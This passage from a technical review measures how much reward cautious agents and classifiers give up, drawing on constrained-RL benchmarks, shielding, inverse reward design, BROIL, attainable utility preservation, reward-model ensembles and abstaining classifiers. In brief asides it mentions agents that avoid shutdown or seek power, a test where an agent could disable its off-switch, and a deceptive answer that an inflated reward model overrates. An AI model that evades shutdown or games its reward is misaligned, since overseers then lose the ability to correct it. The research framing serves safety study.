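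| Car drives to goals, level 2 | 12.5 | 9.8 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 28% |
| Point robot presses buttons, level 1 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 10% |
| Point robot circles, level 1 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 99% |
| Ant runs under a speed limit | 3,089 | 3,239 | 3,285 | 3,290 | 107% |

On the first task, tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowers return by 0.11 points per unit, tightening it from 15 to 5 lowers return by 0.21 per unit, and tightening it from 5 to 0 lowers return by 0.78 per unit, about seven times the initial rate. A strict budget forces long detours when hazards lie between the robot and its goals, but it hardly matters when the robot can do its task just as well without touching anything.

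The ant does slightly better with a budget of zero. Moghimi and Ávila Pires watched the learned policies and saw that running robots tend to use up their budget early by going too fast, then slow down. They suspect this change of pace makes the robots unstable.

A budget of zero can also stop an agent from learning the task. HASARD has a version in which a single violation ends the episode or wipes out the agent's progress. In five of the six tasks, the PPO-Lagrangian agent mostly learned to do nothing, and its reward fell to nearly zero. Reward dropped from 42.4 to 1.15 on Volcanic Venture and from 36.4 to 0.01 on Remedy Rush.

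The rule doesn't require such losses, since HASARD is designed so that an agent can always avoid safety costs. But an early mistake is penalized so heavily that the agent stops exploring before it finds a safe way to earn reward. The exception was Precipice Plunge, where PPO-Lagrangian learned to take the stairs and earned 194, compared with 147 under a budget of 50.

### Three sources of loss

Let $J_u$ be the unconstrained agent's return and $J$ the constrained agent's. Let $J^*_d$ be the best return possible within the budget $d$, and $J^*_c$ the best return possible at the safety cost $c$ that the constrained agent actually incurs. Then

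$$J_u - J = \underbrace{(J_u - J^*_d)}_{\text{forced by the rule}} + \underbrace{(J^*_d - J^*_c)}_{\text{unused budget}} + \underbrace{(J^*_c - J)}_{\text{algorithm}}$$

In the warehouse, the rule forces a reward loss of 10, from 90 on the ramp to 80 in the gallery. The robot that alternates between the ramp and the corridor loses another 5 because its multiplier is unstable. A robot that always takes the corridor avoids this instability but loses 20 because it doesn't use its full budget.

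Outside toy examples nobody knows $J^*_d$ exactly, but sometimes the unconstrained agent stays within the budget anyway, so the constraint forces no loss of reward. On the second level of Walker Pathway in CRAX, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 10,434 at a safety cost of 21.8, under the budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian earned 35 per cent less, the PID agent 60 per cent less, and FOCOPS and CRPO about 92 per cent less. These losses came entirely from the algorithms and from unused budget. Unused budget explains little of PPO-Lagrangian's loss, since its safety cost was 20.0.

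The same holds for the first level of Humanoid Height, where PPO-Lagrangian lost 47 per cent and used only a quarter of its budget. A Lagrangian agent built on soft actor-critic instead of PPO earned 4,988 there, close to PPO's 5,230.

CRAX's training update may explain some of the unused budget, because it compares the safety cost per step with the budget divided by the full length of an episode. For example, a humanoid that falls halfway through a 1,000-step episode with a total safety cost of 20 is within its budget of 25. But its safety cost per step is 0.04, above the limit of 0.025, so the multiplier still rises. PPO-Lagrangian used between 26 and 66 per cent of its budget on the four level 1 tasks where the robot can fall, and at least 70 per cent on the other four.

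Unstable multipliers account for a clear share of the reward loss on HASARD. The PID agent differs from PPO-Lagrangian only in how it updates the multiplier, yet on Precipice Plunge it earned a reward of 232, compared with 147 for PPO-Lagrangian, at almost the same safety cost. Across all six tasks on the easiest level, including those where an agent slightly exceeded the cost limit, PPO-Lagrangian keeps an average of 67 per cent of PPO's reward and the PID agent keeps 83 per cent. On CRAX, however, the PID agent earned less than PPO-Lagrangian on six of the eight level 1 tasks.

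A multiplier that can rise but not fall is even worse. Moghimi and Ávila Pires measure only the amount by which an episode exceeds its budget, which is never negative, so the plain update cannot lower the multiplier. With that update, their car's return was 13.3 at a budget of zero. Adding a tiny tolerance, which lets the multiplier fall when violations are negligible, raised the return to between 26 and 28.

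Ordinary training settings can affect reward more than safety-specific ones. PPO's clip setting limits how much each update changes the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push rose from 25.3 to 81.2, while its safety cost stayed at about 25. In the CRAX table, unconstrained PPO had a reward of 64.5 with the old setting. The safety methods' own settings changed reward by a factor of about 2.5 at most, except for PPOSauté, which was very sensitive to them. Much of PPO-Lagrangian's apparent loss of reward to safety on this task therefore came from poor tuning. PPO might also improve with the new setting, so the remaining gap is unknown.

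Experiments with the car on Safety-Gymnasium separate the reward lost because of the algorithm from the reward lost because of unused budget. All four agents below have an average budget of 25. Each row after the first changes one thing about the agent in the row above, and the second row also includes general improvements.

| Agent | Return | Safety cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
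| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.8 | 22.6 | not reported |
| Lagrangian agent with better value learning | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% |
| The same, tracking its remaining budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% |
| The same, penalised only for exceeding the budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

Better value learning more than doubles the return without using more of the budget, so at least 22 points of PPO-Lagrangian's loss come from the algorithm. The last agent's return is 18 per cent lower than that of the one above it, and it leaves most of its budget unused, but it exceeds its budget in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes rather than a third. The unused budget is a waste if only the average matters, but a designer who cares about every episode might accept the lower return.

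### Shielding

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) tested a method under a safety rule that limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. In theory, the method loses almost no reward beyond the loss that the rule makes unavoidable.

The shield first computes the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from each state. The agent starts with a risk allowance equal to the overall limit. Whenever it acts, it assigns a new allowance to each state it might reach next. The probability-weighted average of the new allowances must not exceed the current one, and no state may receive less than its lowest achievable risk.

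Say a robot with a risk allowance of 5 per cent considers a move that leads to room A or room B with equal probability. If the lowest achievable risk is 8 per cent in A and zero in B, the robot can make the move by assigning allowances of 8 per cent to A and 2 per cent to B, which average 5 per cent. If the lowest risk in A were 12 per cent, the average would be at least 6 per cent, and the shield would block the move.

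Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses its actions from the current state and allowance stays within the overall limit, including during training. They also prove that the best shielded policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy if the computed risks are exact. A multiplier doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within the limit during training. On CRAX's Humanoid Velocity, for instance, P3O finished within its budget but on average exceeded it by more than 100 per cent while learning.

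The experiments included four grid tasks in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a target and must avoid bombs or lava. The permitted risk was 5 per cent with bombs and 1 per cent with lava. The shielded agent's average reward reached 1 or almost 1 on all four tasks, so obeying the risk limit required giving up almost no reward. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO learned to obey the limit, but neither learned to earn a high reward on every task.

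Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that strict limits slow CPO and PPO-Lagrangian down, so they repeated the tests with a permitted risk of 50 per cent. CPO then found the best policy on the easier bomb task, though much more slowly than the shielded agent, and PPO-Lagrangian did not find it. On the other three grid tasks, neither method converged within a million steps, whereas the shielded agent had needed at most 100,000.

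This comparison favours the shield in two ways. The shield received a model of the dangers in advance, while the other agents had to discover them by running into them. The multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian also started at 10, so at first a 10 per cent risk cancelled the entire reward for reaching the target, whereas CRAX's agents started with a multiplier of zero. Still, the results show that an agent with a reliable model of what is dangerous may give up little reward to follow a strict safety rule. Such models exist for grids and simple games, the largest here being a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, but they are much harder to obtain for a robot in a building full of people.

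### Is unconstrained reward a fair yardstick?

The unconstrained agent earns some of its reward by breaking the safety rule, so these comparisons arguably hold safe agents to a standard they can't meet. In CRAX's Point Circle, the robot earns most by circling at a set distance from a central point. In a recorded level 3 episode, PPO circled at that distance outside the permitted area from start to finish. On Humanoid Velocity, PPO's safety cost of 1,153 means it broke the speed limit on more than half of the 2,000 steps. An agent that obeys the rule can't earn this reward, so it would be wrong to count the missing reward as a failure of the safe agent.

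PPO's reward can also be too low a baseline. On the second level of Armament Burden, PPO earned 4.2, while an agent that subtracted the safety cost from its reward earned 7.6. Overloading slows the agent down, so the safety cost steered it towards a better strategy that PPO had missed. Percentage losses also depend on how much reward an agent can earn without making progress. In Humanoid Height, the reward includes one point per step regardless of speed, so a humanoid that stood still for 1,000 steps would earn about 1,000, or 19 per cent of PPO's reward on level 1.

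A fairer standard for judging an algorithm is the best return anyone has achieved within the budget. Tomilin and colleagues had a person play ten episodes of every HASARD task. On the hardest level, the player stayed within the budget throughout:

| Task, level 3 | PPO | PPO-PID | Human player | PPO-PID as share of PPO | PPO-PID as share of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 2.0 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 140% | 31% |
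| Remedy Rush | 53.2 | 13.5 | 36.9 | 25% | 37% |
| Collateral Damage | 34.9 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 42% | 88% |
| Precipice Plunge | 487.2 | 54.0 | 104.6 | 11% | 52% |

On Remedy Rush, the human player earned 69 per cent of PPO's reward, so obeying the rule requires giving up at most 31 per cent, but the PID agent lost 75 per cent. On Collateral Damage, the PID agent earned nearly as much reward as the player, so most of its loss relative to PPO may be unavoidable. The player had more controls than the agents but slower reactions, and a better player might show that the unavoidable losses are smaller on both tasks.

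Caution does not explain all of the gap between agent and player. In Armament Burden, the player dropped heavy weapons far from the delivery zone so that lighter ones might appear closer by. None of the trained agents learned to do this, including PPO, which had no safety budget. Training can also remove some of the excess caution. When Tomilin and colleagues trained the PID agent on the easier levels of Remedy Rush before the hardest one, with the same total number of steps, its reward rose from 6.7 to 18.8. Its safety cost rose from 3.9 to 4.9, still within the budget.

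## What do agents lose when the reward function itself is in doubt?

An agent with a safety budget still assumes that its reward function is correct. Designers often write reward functions that work in the situations they had in mind but fail in others. A cautious agent can consider several candidate reward functions and choose plans that do acceptably under all of them. Researchers can measure how much reward the agent loses through this caution by running experiments in which only they know the correct reward function.

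### Inverse reward design

In the main example of *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function, called the proxy, gives it an arbitrary value. A robot that follows the proxy literally may drive into the lava.

Inverse reward design treats the proxy as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes that she chose a proxy that led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Each candidate reward function is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature of the terrain, and its probability is

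$$P(w \mid \text{proxy}) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ counts how often the robot meets each feature when it follows the proxy in the training environment, $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy, and $Z(w)$ corrects for candidates under which every proxy would score highly. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count is zero, the weight on lava drops out of $w\cdot\tilde\phi$, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

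The robot then samples a set of candidates and takes the path $\xi$ with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\, \min_{w}\; w\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps in which 5 per cent of the squares were lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In another, two sensors agreed during training, but only one of them registered lava as the target. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in both versions, while the literal one often drove into it. The cautious robot also did well with only 50 raw measurements per square and no feature for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier with categories only for dirt, grass and target first labelled each square.

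The experiment measured the share of runs that touched lava, not the return, so it doesn't show how much return the agent lost by being cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it does lose some, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, "like a giant pot of gold".

Suppose the warehouse robot finds a shortcut across a floor marking it has never seen. The shortcut is worth 100 under 19 of the robot's 20 equally likely candidate reward functions and −100 under the last. The corridor is worth 60 under all 20. A worst-case planner takes the corridor, while a risk-neutral one takes the shortcut. The worst-case planner therefore does worse by 40 if the marking is harmless and better by 160 if it is a hazard.

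### What the worst case is measured against

With several candidate reward functions, adding a constant to the value of every plan under each candidate can change which plan has the best worst case if the constants differ between candidates. The designer therefore has to choose a reference point to which all candidates give the same value.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
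| Value of plan A | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Value of plan B | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| A compared with B | +20 | −5 | −5 |
| B compared with A | −20 | +5 | −20 |

The robot leaves its reference plan only for a plan that is at least as good under every candidate reward function. It therefore keeps B when B is the reference, because A could be 5 worse, and keeps A when A is the reference, because B could be 20 worse. If the two candidates are equally likely, A is worth 7.5 more than B on average, so caution lowers the expected reward by 7.5 when B is the reference and by nothing when A is.

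Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the robot's starting state, its typical behaviour in the training environment, and the other paths available on the map. Typical training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

The robot can also take the worst case for a whole path or separately for each step. Suppose a path crosses one blue square and one green square. One candidate reward function gives blue +2 and green −1, and the other gives the reverse, so both value the path at +1. The lowest value of each square is −1, so a robot that takes the minimum at each step values the path at −2. It stays where it is and gets 0, which is 1 less than it would have earned on the path under either candidate.

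In the lava experiments, the step-by-step minimum nevertheless kept robots out of the lava much more often than the whole-path minimum did, probably because the robot works with a limited sample of candidate reward functions. The step-by-step minimum can rely on different candidates to penalise different kinds of dangerous terrain, while the whole-path minimum needs a single candidate that penalises them all.

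*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim of risk-averse planning as low variance in reward, and planning for the worst case as one way to achieve it. But reducing variance can conflict with improving the worst case. A plan worth 70 under one candidate reward function and 100 under another has a higher variance than a plan worth 60 under both, even though it is better under each.

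### Weighing the average against the worst cases

A designer may want some protection without planning only for the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced a method called BROIL that maximises a mixture:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[J(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[J(\pi,R)]$$

$J(\pi,R)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ if $R$ is the true reward function. The first term averages this return over all candidate reward functions. The second, the conditional value at risk, averages it over only the worst ones, which are the worst 5 per cent when $\alpha = 0.95$. The agent is risk-neutral when $\lambda = 1$ and fully cautious when $\lambda = 0$.

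In the warehouse example, the shortcut is worth 90 on average and −100 in the worst 5 per cent of cases, while the corridor is worth 60 in both. The robot takes the shortcut if $90\lambda - 100(1-\lambda) > 60$, which requires $\lambda$ above 0.84. At any lower value, it takes the corridor, giving up 30 in average return and improving its worst case by 160.

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on the problem of when a factory should replace machine parts. Replacement is expensive, but neglect carries a small chance of a very large bill, which grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled reward functions, the risk-neutral policy never replaced anything, while the fully cautious one always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. They report that giving up a little average return greatly improved returns in the worst 1 per cent of cases.

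The other test of BROIL used a grid of white and red squares and a single demonstration that stayed on white, which left open how bad red was. BROIL did better, both on average and in the worst cases, than a neutral imitation method and LPAL, an older method that plans for the worst possible reward function. LPAL avoided red squares but was also designed to match exactly how often the demonstrator visited each kind of square. As a result, it moved partly at random and didn't always reach the exit quickly. LPAL's worst case covers even reward functions that contradict the demonstration, so part of its loss comes from considering too broad a set of candidates.

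The reference point mattered here too. BROIL's fully cautious policy avoided red squares completely when it measured return relative to the demonstrator, but with absolute return it took a short cut through one, because white squares might also carry penalties and a longer route crosses more of them.

### The trade-off in simulated robots

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to robots with continuous movements. Three of their tasks offer a gamble whose terms can be worked out from the task descriptions. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and its reward depends on its position on a track. In the navigation task, a robot can cut through grey terrain, and in Reacher, an arm can pass through a red area. Staying at the centre of the track, or avoiding the grey or red area, counts as zero.

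| Task | Average value of the gamble | Worst value |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, for each unit left of centre | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Navigation, for each step on grey terrain | +5 | −500 |
| Reacher, for each step in the red area | +1.4 | −2 |

The printed formula for the navigation task reverses the signs, but the accompanying text treats positive numbers as bonuses. A fully cautious agent declines all three gambles. On the grey terrain it gives up 5 per step to avoid a possible loss of 500, but on the track it gives up 0.4 to avoid a possible loss of only 0.2, half as much.

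The agents became more cautious as $\lambda$ fell, and on CartPole and the navigation task average return fell as the worst cases improved. But in the navigation task, the fully cautious policy, trained with $\lambda = 0$, did worse than the one trained with $\lambda = 0.2$ both on average and in the worst cases. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, since an agent with $\lambda = 0$ learns only from the candidate reward functions under which it is currently doing worst, and that group can change abruptly.

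In further tests, the agents had to infer the reward from a few comparisons between demonstrations. The neutral agent in the table, Bayesian REX, infers candidate reward functions the same way as the cautious agent but maximises their average.

| Task and measure | Neutral agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces of rubbish collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in the forbidden zone | 1.2 | 0.1 |
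| Reacher: steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Reacher: steps in the uncertain area | 13.5 | 1.7 |

Caution improved performance on TrashBot, where the cautious agent collected five times as much rubbish as the neutral one. In the demonstrations, good behaviour nearly always occurred in the white part of the map, so the average candidate reward function rewarded being there about as much as collecting rubbish. The neutral agent therefore had little reason to collect any. Many individual candidates gave the white area a negative weight, and the cautious agent could do well under those only by collecting rubbish. On Reacher, the difference in steps at the target was small relative to the variation between episodes, so the safe conclusion is that caution did not reduce performance there. In a boxing video game, the cautious agent landed 23.9 more hits than it took, compared with 1.7 for the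 best of the other methods.

These results somewhat favour caution because Javed and colleagues report results at the best $\lambda$ for each task, 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for boxing. A $\lambda$ of 1 gives the neutral agent, so a search over $\lambda$ can hardly do worse than that agent. A designer who had to choose $\lambda$ without seeing the true reward might do less well.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

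Inverse reward design and BROIL both need a set of candidates that includes something close to the true reward function. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, does without one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an agent for changing how well it could pursue a collection of auxiliary goals, which can be random:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

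Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could earn on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. A larger $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious. Breaking a vase reduces the agent's ability to pursue many goals that involve vases, so it incurs a penalty even if none of the auxiliary goals is the one the designer cares about. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from acquiring power or avoiding shutdown.

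Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds with $\lambda = 0.67$. In four, a version that planned ahead with a perfect model earned the full reward without causing the side effect being tested, such as wedging a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. In the fifth, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. It let itself be shut down and earned nothing, as the researchers wanted.

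A heavy enough penalty stops the agent from finishing the task. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. Every $Q_i(s,a)$ is then zero, the fraction in the formula equals 1, and the agent's reward for finishing is $1-\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.67$ this reward is 0.33, enough to make finishing worthwhile. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the reward is negative and the agent never enters the goal, so the return on the task drops abruptly from 1 to 0. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

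### Return kept in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved AUP to SafeLife, a game in which coloured cells live and die according to simple rules. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. It isn't told to leave green patterns alone, and the researchers count damage to them as a side effect. The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

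| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | above PPO's | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove patterns, easy | about equal to PPO's | about 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | below PPO's | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, AUP at its usual setting, with a penalty weight that rose to 0.1 by the end of the run, kept 98 per cent of PPO's return with just over half the side effects. With a final weight of 0.5 the agent became more conservative, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

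An extra penalty can't raise the best achievable return, so AUP's gains over PPO must come from better learning. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happens to guide the agent towards the task. The near-zero loss is therefore a net result, and faster learning may have offset some reward lost to caution. The agents were also evaluated in the same environments they had trained in.

The form of the penalty matters as much as its weight. A simpler agent, penalised for every cell that differed from its initial state, earned less reward than AUP on all four tasks. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned none, because cells changed whatever it did. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, reports an even worse trade-off with similar penalties. On one task that was already hard without a penalty, fairly mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding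 the exit and didn't improve its safety score.

### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models for language models raise a similar problem, since different reward models can fit the same human preference data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several and compares three ways of combining their scores. Mean optimisation takes the average, worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average minus $\lambda$ times the variance between the models.

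Suppose that five reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.1 × variance | Average − 1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.96 | 5.6 |
| Deceptive | 32, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | −4.2 | −123.4 |
| Excellent | 9, 9, 9, 9, 4 | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 4 |

Averaging the models' scores selects the deceptive answer, because one faulty model scores it far too high. Using the lowest score, or penalising variance with a weight of 1, avoids that error but selects the plain answer over the excellent one, which one model scores too low. Penalising variance with a weight of 0.1 selects the excellent answer. If the majority of the models are right, the excellent answer is worth 9, the plain one 6 and the deceptive one 3. Strong pessimism then yields 3 more than averaging and 3 less than mild pessimism.

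Averaging is common, but the 2023 paper points out that it isn't cautious, since one inflated score can raise the average. Sahoo and colleagues averaged scores in their reward-hacking experiment. A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), uses only the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules in its ensemble, on the grounds that they had proved more effective.

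Worst-case optimisation protects against overestimates only if at least one model in the ensemble doesn't share them. If all five models overrate long answers, the lowest score is inflated too. Separate models take a lot of compute to train, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives each reward function its own final layer on top of one shared network. It also describes earlier work by Gleave and Irving (2022), in which this kind of design gave much better estimates of its own uncertainty. That improvement was only weakly related to performance on summarisation tasks, so better uncertainty estimates don't guarantee better answers.

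### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent that may ask for help can limit what it loses to caution. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyse an idealised agent that keeps a large collection of world models, each of which predicts both observations and rewards. The agent ranks them by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a share $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among the models it has kept:

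$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\, \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 per cent. At $\beta = 0.95$, the agent plans for the first three and ignores the fourth, so a far-fetched model can't paralyse it by itself.

At every step, the agent may defer to a mentor, such as a person. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to compute the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If its worst-case value is 0.5, the mentor's value is 0.8 and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15 per cent chance of deferring. It always defers when its worst-case value is zero.

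Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy are both among the models considered, and that the rewards the agent actually receives always exceed some positive minimum. The agent also has unlimited computing power. Since the result concerns the long run, it doesn't bound what the agent loses while it learns.

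In the long run, a pessimistic agent performs at least as well as the mentor, but it may still perform much worse than the best policy. If the warehouse mentor always takes the corridor, a robot that always does the same satisfies the theorem, even if a harmless shortcut would earn 40 more on every trip.

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem has a similar drawback. For any event in a broad class, the designer can set $\beta$ high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The event need not be bad, so this agent would also tend not to be the first to do something useful. They mention an experiment by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism of an older kind did more harm than good.

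### A case where the lowest score can't decide

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a system that generates several responses to a prompt and must select a good one. A good response has a reward of 1, and a bad one has a reward of 0. The system has a set of candidate reward functions and some labelled examples. A pessimistic selector discards the candidates that contradict the examples or assign 0 to every available response. It then gives each response the lowest reward that any remaining candidate assigns to it.

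Pessimistic selection works when the candidate reward functions differ only in how strict they are. If the possible responses to each prompt have a fixed order and every candidate accepts them up to some cutoff, the earliest available response is good under every remaining candidate, and the pessimistic selector picks it. Hanneke and colleagues show that a system that commits to a single good-or-bad reward function before it sees the available responses can fail on the same problem.

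Their counterexample has infinitely many prompts and two possible responses to each. On every prompt except one, the first response is certainly good and the second may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt the roles are reversed, and the system doesn't know in advance which prompt that is. When a new prompt arrives with both responses available, the remaining candidates include all of these:

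| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate C | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 0 |

All the candidates agree that at least one response is good, but the lowest rewards are equal and give no basis for a choice.

The system could do better with the information it has by always picking the first response unless its examples show that response to be bad. This rule can fail on only one prompt. If that prompt is common, it will probably have appeared in the examples, and if it is rare, the error hardly matters. The pessimistic selector can't take advantage of this, because it gives the unlikely case that a new prompt is the exception as much weight as the far likelier case that it isn't.

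Hanneke and colleagues propose a tournament instead. The system learns from its examples to pick the better of two responses when exactly one is good. It then compares every pair of available responses and selects the response with the most wins. If at least one response is good and the system correctly judges every pair containing one good and one bad response, the winner must be good. With $B$ bad responses, a good response has at least $B$ wins, while a bad response can beat only the other bad ones and so has at most $B-1$.

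The guarantee assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the generator produces good responses reasonably often. If one response in five is good, 19 responses include at least one good one about 98.6 per cent of the time. The candidates also must not be too varied. Hanneke and colleagues measure this variety by the largest number of response pairs for which the candidates allow every combination of preferences, and they prove that a system can learn to select good responses if and only if this number is finite. The number is 1 in the counterexample, so the pessimistic selector fails on a problem that is close to the easiest kind by this measure.

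## How often do selective classifiers abstain?

A selective classifier can leave an input to a person, just as Cohen and Hutter's agent could hand a decision to its mentor. Researchers have measured how often these classifiers abstain on many standard datasets, and the resulting loss is easier to quantify than the loss from any other form of caution.

Formally, it combines an ordinary classifier $f$ with a rule $g$, which equals 1 when the classifier should answer and 0 when it should abstain. The rule usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. The commonest score is the softmax response, the highest probability that the network assigns to any label. Two numbers then describe performance:

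$$\text{answer coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{error among answered inputs} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\,g(x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

Lowering the threshold raises answer coverage and usually raises the error too. The risk-coverage curve plots error against coverage. Many papers report only the area under this curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that this area is a weighted average of the errors. An error on an input with higher confidence than a share $G$ of all inputs has weight $-\ln(1-G)$. This weight is 0.7 at the median and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, so confident errors count most. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) applies the same measures to language models.

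### The best threshold

Suppose that an error costs $e$, an abstention costs $a$, and the classifier's answer is correct with probability $p$. Answering then costs $e(1-p)$ on average, so the classifier should answer when

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{a}{e}$$

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off in 1970.

Suppose a warehouse camera reads the destination labels on 1,000 parcels. Its confidence is 99 per cent for 500 of them, 95 per cent for 200, 90 per cent for 100, 75 per cent for 120 and 50 per cent for the last 80. These confidences are accurate, so the camera misreads 5 labels in the first group and 40 in the last. The penalty for a misread label is 100 points. The last three columns give the total penalty when the penalty for a check by hand is 8, 20 or 40 points.

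| Lowest confidence answered | Answer coverage | Errors | Error among answered | Check costs 8 | Check costs 20 | Check costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 4,500 | 10,500 | 20,500 |
| 95% | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | **3,900** | 7,500 | 13,500 |
| 90% | 80% | 25 | 3.1% | 4,100 | **6,500** | 10,500 |
| 75% | 92% | 55 | 6.0% | 6,140 | 7,100 | **8,700** |
| 50% | 100% | 95 | 9.5% | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

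Chow's rule sets the threshold at 92, 80 and 60 per cent for the three check penalties, and each time this selects the row with the lowest overall penalty. If the penalty for a check is more than 50 points, the camera should always answer.

The neutral agent here is a classifier that always answers. When each check deducts 40 points, the best threshold gains 800 points over the neutral agent, but the strictest loses 11,000. Of the 500 parcels that the camera leaves unread at the strictest threshold, it would have read 410 correctly.

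Often nobody knows how harmful an error or an abstention would be. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. In such cases, designers may set a limit on the error and maximise coverage, or set a coverage target and minimise the error.

### Answer coverage under an error limit

Geifman and El-Yaniv took networks that others had designed for standard image sets and looked for the threshold that would answer the most images within a given error limit. Their method sorts a sample of labelled images by confidence and tries a series of thresholds. For each one it counts the $k$ errors among the $n$ answered images and solves

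$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'$$

for $b$. If the true error rate were $b$ or higher, a sample with so few errors would turn up with probability at most $\delta'$. The method looks for the laxest threshold whose $b$ is below the limit. They allowed a failure probability of 0.001 in total, which the method divides equally among the thresholds it tries, about 15 for ImageNet.

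ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its "top-5" version counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. With the error limit set at 2 per cent, the ResNet-50 network answered 59.35 per cent of the test images (the "almost 60%" in the paper's abstract). Its error on those images was 1.89 per cent. An older network, VGG-16, answered 53.5 per cent.

Under the guarantee, the true error among images the classifier answers is within the limit for 999 in 1,000 possible samples of labelled images. The guarantee applies only to new images from the same distribution and does not ensure any particular coverage.

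| Task | 1% limit | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 79% | 85% | 96% | – | – |
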